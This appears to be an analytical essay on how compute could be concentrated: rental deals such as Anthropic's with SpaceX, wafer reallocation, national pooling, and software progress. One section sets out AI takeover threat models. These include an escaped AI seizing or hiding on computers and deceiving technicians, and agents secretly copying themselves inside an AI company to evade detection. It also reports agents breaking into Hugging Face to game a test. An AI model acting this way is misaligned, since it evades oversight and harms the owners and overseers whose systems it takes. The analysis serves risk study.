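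A developer that controlled every AI chip in the world would find it harder to use them all for one training run than to use chips in one place. The estimated 40 million chips are spread across many sites, and the largest, Colossus 2, has less than 4% of them. The chips also come from several makers, and code written for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic already uses all three, so it can use more of the world's spare capacity than a developer that has used only one kind.

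### Reassigning a company's own chips

Google could give its AI lab, Google DeepMind, much more compute without renting or buying any. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used about 1.6 million of them. Giving DeepMind all of them would have increased its compute about 2.5-fold, equivalent to ten months of industry growth. The exact split of Google's chips isn't publicly known, so the increase could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to fourfold.

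Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Taking those chips back for its own use would also set back a competitor. But Google would lose the rental income, and it would have to break contracts or wait for them to end.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, some of them not yet installed, and its AI lab probably used about a million. According to third-party estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI compute ran the systems that choose which posts and ads to show, which is how Meta makes most of its money. Meta could double its lab's compute by switching them off, but it would then have trouble paying for more chips.

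### How Colossus 1 passed to a competitor

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and acquired the Colossus 1 data center in the deal. On May 6, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent the entire data center, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 MW. The two companies compete directly, since SpaceXAI's Grok is a rival to Claude.

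The transfer was quick. Anthropic expected to have all of the chips within a month, and it doubled some customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would begin ramping up Claude on Colossus "in the next few days," according to Techopedia.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has as much compute as 276,000 H100s. Moving that capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have increased Anthropic's end-of-2025 compute by 23%, about as much as the industry grows in ten weeks, and reduced SpaceXAI's by 45%. Anthropic would have gone from having 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI to having 4.3 times as much. SpaceXAI has since added far more compute at Colossus 2 than it gave up, though it rents out some of the new capacity too.

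SpaceX itself had trouble using Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, describes delays in sending data to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, an aging network, and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. These are serious problems for training because chips training one model usually have to wait for each other's results before continuing, so the slowest chips and connections set the pace. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier because each copy needs only a small group of chips close together. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference. A developer that takes over a patchwork of other companies' chips would probably have to use them for inference too, although running more copies can still speed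 up its research if some of them do research.

The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in both companies' filings:

| Date | Terms or event |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips at both sites |
| October 2026 | Anthropic discloses amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion |
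| December 2026 | Anthropic expects to have all the capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month |
| January and March 2027 | Either company can first give 90 days' notice on each of the two agreements |
| April and May 2027 | The earliest the agreements could end |

At the June price, each chip cost Anthropic about $5.30 an hour. Some of the chips were much more powerful than an H100, but Epoch AI still thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium. A year's rent came to $15 billion, more than the estimated $12.9 billion it cost to build and equip Colossus 1.

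By November, SpaceX was making more than half of its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Elon Musk had sidelined some of the company's own AI projects, including Grok Imagine, and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips. So a data center's owner may not be the one who uses it, because a rival that can earn more from the chips can afford to pay more for them than they are worth to the owner's own AI lab.

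Anthropic also risks losing the capacity it rents. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the compute by the end of May 2027. Building a new data center to replace it would usually take one to two years.

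Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that much of the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's will come later. Anthropic has $213.8 billion in arrangements that can be ended early or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. It expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Its firm long-term commitments for the year to that date come to about $45.8 billion, while the SpaceX agreements cost $37 billion a year at full price. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centers.

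### Taking wafers from phone makers

AI companies can also take over chip-making capacity. The easiest target is TSMC's 3-nanometer production, because phone makers still use a large part of it. TSMC, which Chiam and colleagues call a "kingmaker," decides who gets the wafers, and in 2026 it has favored AI.

They estimate that phone makers would use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Redirecting 25% of them to AI would be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s. The TPUs would provide about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what the industry would sell in 2026 if sales grew 2.5-fold. Redirecting 5% of the wafers would be enough for only about 100,000 Rubins.

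But the extra processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, which was already sold out. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 Rubins would take about 200 million gigabytes, or around 5% of the 2026 demand implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Unless memory makers produced more, Nvidia could finish the extra Rubins only by taking memory from other AI chips. Nvidia might gain from that, but the world's total compute would hardly change.

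Phones use ordinary memory. If sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory freed up would equal nearly 80% of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times the wafer area per bit, so converting that production would meet only 20% to 27% of the year's demand, though this would easily cover the extra Rubins. AI companies would have had to pay more than their existing contract prices to persuade manufacturers to convert, and AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer sales to fall by only 10% to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for that.

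The 1/*s* rule also applies here. Taking all of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 would have given AI companies at most 70% more than they were due to get, and by 2027 the possible gain should shrink to 16%. A single company could still take wafers from other AI companies, but it would have to outbid buyers as rich and eager as itself. It would also wait four to seven months for finished chips, far longer than Anthropic waited for Colossus 1.

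### Pooling a country's compute

A government could bring together more compute than any company could rent. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI article, examines what would happen if the US government combined the country's private AI compute into one project. It assumes strong political support and annual spending of up to $244 billion, the same share of the economy as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo program.

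They calculated that the project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A 100-day training run on them could perform about 2 × 10^29 calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. They thought this was about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Pooling alone would provide about one of those two years. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing by about that factor each year. To gain the second year, the project would have to devote far more of its compute than usual to one training run. Berg and Ho acknowledge that extra chips can't always shorten the smaller tests developers run before a big training run.

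The industry has grown faster than the study projected. If the United States has 72% of the estimated 40 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026, in line with its share of sales since 2022, it already has about 29 million. Private companies are also spending several times the study's figure of $244 billion a year. A national project starting now would therefore gain mostly by pooling compute that companies have already bought.

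Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 GW for all 27 million H100-equivalents, looks too low. They found that newly planned gas plants could supply that much. Their calculation assumes 40% utilization and seems to assume that chips therefore draw 40% of their maximum power. A chip doing 40% of its maximum work usually draws much more than that. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 GW, not counting cooling.

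The difference matters mainly if the government wants all the chips in one place. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could expand the Abilene site to 7.4 GW by taking about 2% of Texas's generating capacity. Expanding it to 23 GW would take about 13%. Chips left where they are would already have power, but the government would have to run the training across many sites.

The main legal tool Berg and Ho consider is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. They think the government could use it to get turbines sooner and to take electricity from existing plants. A priority order could also require a cloud company to serve the national project ahead of its other customers. The Manhattan Project had a similar right to have its orders filled first, and officials used the Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19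 pandemic. But Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The government would need other legal authority to take ownership of the data centers, and it would have to pay compensation. In April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without Congress. An AI company could bring a similar case. If the courts ruled as quickly, the government would have time to use the chips but probably not to finish a large training run.

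Pooling would also cut off much of the money that pays for new chips, because the companies' customers would lose service. Unless the government replaced that money, the project might start with a large lead and then grow more slowly than the industry would have.

China has less to gain from pooling because it has less compute. It had about 10% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so a project that combined every AI chip in the country would have had around 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone.

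### Checks on private transfers

Buying a company is the slowest of the private routes. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, both sides in a large acquisition generally have to notify the antitrust agencies and wait 30 days, or much longer if the agencies ask for more information. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020 and gave up in February 2022, after the US government sued to block the deal and regulators elsewhere objected.

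A rental may need no approval. As Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains, AI companies that sign these deals get reserved chips, network capacity and storage, not the data center. Since the customer doesn't acquire a company or a building, merger rules usually don't apply. SpaceX told the SEC that its Anthropic agreements were part of its ordinary business and that it didn't have to file them as exhibits. Since November 2026, however, a cloud provider may need an export license to rent to Chinese companies.

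Regulators can try to treat a close partnership as a merger, but this takes time. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The US government can also sue under antitrust law over contracts that unreasonably restrict competition. Those cases often last for years, whereas Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in about a month.

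## Could an AI seize computers or destroy its rivals' capacity?

An AI that took over computers without permission wouldn't have to outbid other buyers or wait for a merger review. But most of the computers it could reach would be scattered, and their owners could switch them off. An attacker might gain more on a rival by destroying the rival's equipment, which could take years to replace.

AI agents have already entered outside systems without authorization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how a test scored them. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither investigation is evidence that an AI has held a large amount of compute.

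### How much compute an AI could seize

If the industry had sold about 40 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, an AI that seized 1% of them would have 400,000. That is more than Colossus 1 has, but less than a quarter of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Most AI chips belong to a few large companies. If the five biggest owners still have 71% of the total, everyone else has about 11.6 million H100-equivalents. Seizing a tenth of those would give an AI about 1.2 million, but it would have to keep control of them while thousands of owners noticed unexplained use of their machines.

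Home computers would add less computing power than one might expect from how many there are. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, lets people lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Yet Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a single large Microsoft data center could train models more than 100 times as fast. In 100 days, Folding@home's network could have done about a fifth of the calculations in a recent frontier training run.

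### Scattered chips can run a model more easily than train one

Copies of a finished model can run in different countries without exchanging any data. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so 13 H100 chips have just enough memory to hold a copy. Those chips don't all have to be in the same building. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes a way to run a language model across machines connected only by slow internet links.

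Training is harder to spread out because the machines have to keep exchanging and combining what they have learned. Links inside a data center can carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that machines training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections, using the simplest method, would need about eight days for each exchange. The full run requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years.

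Researchers have found ways to reduce this communication. If each machine works through 500 steps before it exchanges results, the 5,000 years fall to about 10, and compressing the data saves more time. But the machines' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the trained model gets worse as more machines take part. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that training across 10,000 separate groups would take six times as much compute as training in one place to reach the same performance.

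*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a test in which one standard training method ran more than 20 times slower over a 300-megabit internet link than over a 100-gigabit data center network. With compression, a small model trained over the slow link reached about the same quality as one trained in a data center.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, went further and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the public internet. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer chips. It was 63% as efficient as training on a cluster of H100s, even though machines left 607 times. But the model was small, and the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). That is roughly 4,000 times fewer than a recent frontier run.

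Slow links therefore make training less efficient but still possible, and getting enough chips is the larger obstacle. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Internet-based training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would continue, because the volunteer and cryptocurrency networks it used for comparison suggested a limit on how many machines such a project could attract. An AI using machines without permission would also keep losing them as their owners found out.

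An AI that controlled several whole data centers could train much larger models than one with the same number of chips in homes and offices, because each data center would have a huge number of chips with fast connections between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a 10 GW training run across a dozen such sites thousands of kilometers apart.

### Keeping a seized data center running

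A data center needs constant support from people who could withdraw it. A utility can cut off the electricity, a network company can disconnect the site, and the owner can shut down the servers. The racks also overheat quickly if the cooling stops.

The hardware also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption every half hour. Software can restart the work on spare machines, but technicians eventually have to replace the broken ones. An AI without its own workers or robots would have to persuade or deceive technicians into doing this.

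A large seized site would therefore be hard to keep, while scattered machines would be less noticeable but less useful. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that an escaped AI would have three tasks that interfere with each other: hiding, improving itself and gathering resources. Big training runs and large purchases would make it easier to find. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but its rivals would keep growing while it hid.

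One reader replied that secret training runs are easy, since outsiders know no details of the runs at startups such as Thinking Machines. The essay's author answered that the companies supplying the data centers presumably know who their customers are. That seems right, because a startup only has to hide what it is training, while an escaped AI would also have to hide that it exists.

Such an AI might still survive for a long time. A few hundred copies in obscure places could be hard to find, but if they ran on 5,000 H100s, they would have about 1/350 of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If the AI earned money to rent more chips, it would be bidding against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could probably run newer models on the same hardware and earn more from it.

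### Taking control from inside

Most of these problems disappear if the AI acts through a company or government that already controls the data center. The company or government keeps paying for electricity and repairs, and nobody tries to switch the machines off. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that, for this reason, an AI allied with the owner of a large AI company would have an advantage over an escaped one.

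The AI might also gain control without the owner knowing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, describes how this could happen. AI agents would first secretly establish copies of themselves inside an AI company. They would then draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's ability to detect the group. As the company handed more work to AI, the group could come to control the company and its future models, which governments and armed forces might depend on by then.

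In August 2026, Cotra thought AI agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months. The rest is more speculative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Cotra says they didn't put much effort into hiding or planning for the long term.

An AI that gained control of OpenAI would have 11% to 15% of the world's working compute, based on the company's share at the end of 2025. But the takeover would not increase OpenAI's compute relative to Google's or Anthropic's. To outgrow them, the AI would still have to rent, buy or build more, and it would face the same queues as any other developer and the same limit on how much compute it could take over. An AI acting through a government could also use state orders to get compute, and the authorities that might otherwise shut it down would be protecting it.

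### Shrinking a rival instead of growing

If two rivals have 100 chips each, one can get a two-to-one lead either by adding 100 or by destroying 50 of the other's. How long the second kind of lead lasts depends on what the attack destroys. Suppose both rivals' compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year:

| What happens to the victim | Attacker's compute ÷ victim's, right after the attack | After one year | After two years |
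|---|---|---|---|
| It loses half its chips, but new ones arrive as planned | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| It keeps its chips, but can't add any for two years | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Destroying a rival's chips would give the attacker a lead that soon fades, because the lost chips are few compared with those still to come. Destroying the power equipment for a new site would have no effect at first but would later put the victim far behind, so it could do more lasting harm.

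Long lead times help an attacker here. A replacement transformer can take years to arrive, and switchgear makers are booked into 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. A large developer would do better than the second row suggests, because it could send new chips to other sites or pay to move up the queue for equipment. A cyberattack that only shut a site down would also set a developer back for much less time, since nothing would need to be rebuilt.

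### Slow repairs in the Gulf and Russia

Wars in 2026 give some evidence of how long repairs take. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon first talked of restoring connections in several hours. It then said recovery would take at least a day because it had to repair the buildings, power and cooling (404 Media, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). Water from firefighting had caused further damage, according to Fortune (2026).

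The estimate later grew to months, according to *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware). In September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore access to the equipment and data at two of the three sites. This was not an ordinary repair, since Iran had hit Amazon's data centers in the region several times. But losing a few sites does less harm to a company that has many. The disruption stayed local, and Amazon could advise its customers to move to other regions.

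The clearest attack on AI capacity came in October, when Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex in four days. Two shut down completely and the third partly. The three centers housed all three of Yandex's working supercomputers, though the company hasn't said whether the attacks damaged them. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a report that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Yandex gave no date for full recovery. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that most experts expected repairs to take "months, if not years."

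Western sanctions make the equipment harder to replace. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told Reuters that buyers have to import equipment at high cost through indirect routes and find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. An American company could get new chips more easily.

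The amount of compute at risk was also small. The three supercomputers have a combined speed of about 50 petaflops and use Nvidia chips from 2020, which suggests only around a thousand H100-equivalents. Klimarev's claim that the attacks set Russia far behind in AI therefore depends mostly on how hard it is for Russia to buy chips. Sberbank itself estimated that Russia's leading developers were already up to nine months behind their American and Chinese rivals.

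### Retaliation and shared fabs

Ukraine's strikes followed Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and an attacker in an AI race would also have to expect retaliation. If two of three equal rivals each destroy half of the other's compute, neither gains on the other, and the third has twice as much as either. The ability to recover could then matter more than attacking first. Ukraine limited its losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia.

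An attack on chip factories would hurt almost everyone, including the attacker. If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, an AI that wanted more compute would lose most of its future chips, and so would its rivals. This could preserve an existing lead, but a developer that was behind would lose its main means of catching up.

The shortage would last for years. Replacing the EUV machines in TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan would take about a year of ASML's entire output, and the new fabs would need three to five years to reach full production even if the machines arrived on time.

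China would lose less than the United States because Huawei's chips are made in Chinese fabs. But if each country still has its earlier share of the world's compute, the United States has about seven times as much as China. Huawei's output is probably too small to close that gap before TSMC could rebuild.

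## Could better software let one AI pull ahead on the same hardware?

Better methods for training and running models have probably contributed about as much to recent AI progress as additional hardware has, so a developer could in principle pull ahead without new chips. Researchers disagree about whether methods could keep improving quickly if the supply of chips stopped growing. So far, software leads have usually lasted only months.

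### How better methods add to more chips

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains algorithmic efficiency with a curve that plots a model's capability against its training compute. An improvement, such as better filtering of training data, shifts the curve so that a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. If new methods take 1 million chip-hours to do what used to take 6 million, efficiency has risen sixfold. A developer that still uses 6 million chip-hours gets a model that would have taken 36 million with the old methods.

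Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Threefold more chips and sixfold better methods give 3 × 6 = 18 times as much effective compute:

| Yearly change | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips triple, methods stay the same | 3 | 9 |
| Chips stay the same, methods become six times as efficient | 6 | 36 |
| Both | 18 | 324 |

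On these numbers, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year even if all construction stopped, provided that methods improved just as fast without new chips.

### How fast methods have improved

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of methods with the formula

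capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Models in the same family use the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

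The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress. In the formula, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so 18 times the effective compute adds 0.168 × ln(18), or about 0.49 points, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only four models from each family. With k from LLaMA 2 alone, the yearly gain is fourfold, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gain of about threefold a year, based on how well models predict text, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and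 trends?* (2025).

Some improvements also help more when a developer has more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Switching to the Transformer helped as much as multiplying compute by about six in a training run of 10^15 calculations, and by 28 in a run of 10^17. Extrapolating to the compute used for the first Transformer, in 2017, gives a factor of about 91. Part of what looks like progress in methods therefore depends on having more chips.

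Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability gains, while compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the models were trained with. If they overestimate it by more for recent models than for older ones, methods have improved faster than published estimates suggest.

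Kaplan's two statements are compatible because most research compute goes to experiments and unreleased models. A developer may need a huge number of chips to discover a method that lets the final training run use little compute.

Developers can also get more work out of chips when running finished models. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than 8-bit computing power. These gains may be part of the reason, though newer chips also have faster memory and networking.

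### Could AI researchers speed up progress without more chips?

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought think AI research could become a rapid feedback loop. Better software would give a developer AI researchers that are smarter, think faster or take fewer chips to run. Those researchers would find the next improvements sooner, which the developer would use to make still better researchers. The developer could repeat this loop many times while its rivals waited for delivery of a power transformer.

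The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Good ideas also become harder to find, so each new one takes more tests. With a fixed number of chips, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Davidson, puts the objection in terms of a standard economic formula:

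Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

In AI research, K is compute, L is research labor by people or AI, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. The number *a* sets how much weight compute gets relative to labor, and *r* sets how easily one can replace the other. If *r* is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed

a^(1/r)

With *a* = 0.5, unlimited labor can at most double the pace if *r* = −1, but can raise it 32-fold if *r* = −0.2. The formula gives these results for smaller increases in labor:

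| *r* | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

With 10 times the labor, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The value of *r* matters much more once a developer has thousands of times as much research labor as today.

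Even doubling the pace of software progress could matter between rivals. Suppose two developers have the same hardware, and one improves its methods sixfold in a year. If the other moves twice as fast, it improves its methods 36-fold and ends the year with six times as much effective compute, assuming good ideas don't become much harder to find. The industry's hardware, growing 2.5-fold a year, takes about two years to grow sixfold.

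Davidson sets a much higher bar for a software intelligence explosion: a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. At the usual sixfold growth a year, that increase would take about 6.4 years, so research would have to run more than 6.4 times as fast. No amount of labor could achieve that speed if *r* is −0.4, but about 130 times today's labor could if *r* is −0.2, though the real number would be higher because ideas get harder to find. Davidson put the chance of such an explosion at 10% to 40%.

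### Why estimates of *r* disagree

Researchers at Epoch AI suggested −0.4, which comes from a study of US manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other kinds of work range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because the ratio of workers to equipment in those studies typically varies by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Other forecasters surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

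Forethought also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. A skeptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that the largest runs grew faster than total compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers need near-frontier experiments, but it is weak evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because total compute was growing rapidly the whole time.

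Direct estimates haven't settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two versions of the formula gave opposite answers:

- One version counts all research compute, which became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips couldn't replace researchers, the companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers. They didn't, which suggests that chips and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.
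- The other version counts experiments near the size of the largest models, which became more expensive while pay stayed about the same. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't easily replace it.

The answer therefore depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something useful from it. The companies' compute and staff were also both growing when these data were collected, so the data can't directly show what happens when one keeps growing and the other stops.

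*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead ties progress in methods to investment in compute. It models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In this model, if compute growth slows, progress slows in proportion. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, an online essay, replaces the formula above with one whose most important number also can't be measured yet.

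Even if compute did not limit research, progress on fixed hardware would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubled algorithmic efficiency. Otherwise, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would eventually slow it. Researchers estimate the return on research effort from past efficiency gains, but some of those gains, like the Transformer's, grew because developers later trained larger models.

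*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that they do, but only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for training compute to change much. In an invented example, a company's methods improve 3.3-fold in a year, but only 2.5-fold when the new methods are tested with the old amount of compute. That reduces the estimated growth rate by about a quarter, which could still change the conclusion if the return is close to the threshold for an explosion. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

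### Is AI already speeding up research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

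Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. A company whose AI makes its researchers more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and METR's 80% doesn't account for that. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the earlier formula with *r* = 0 and *a* = 0.45. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the inference is plausible because the company's total compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year. Because of that growth, Anthropic's experience is also a poor test of what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

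METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in August 2026. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

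All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached their forecast for the AI researcher in several ways:

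| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

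Several of the methods behind these dates rely on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If Tadepalli is right, AI accounts for a speed-up of less than about 1.4 times, and the February date loses much of its support. The later dates depend less on METR's figure, though Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### How long a software lead lasts

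In late 2025, the top 10 models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, or a little over four months of progress at 0.55 points a year. Several companies had models in this group, so none of them had kept a software lead long enough to get far ahead.

Rivals can often reproduce a result with much less compute than the leader used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At the 16-fold rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute could match today's best model in a year.

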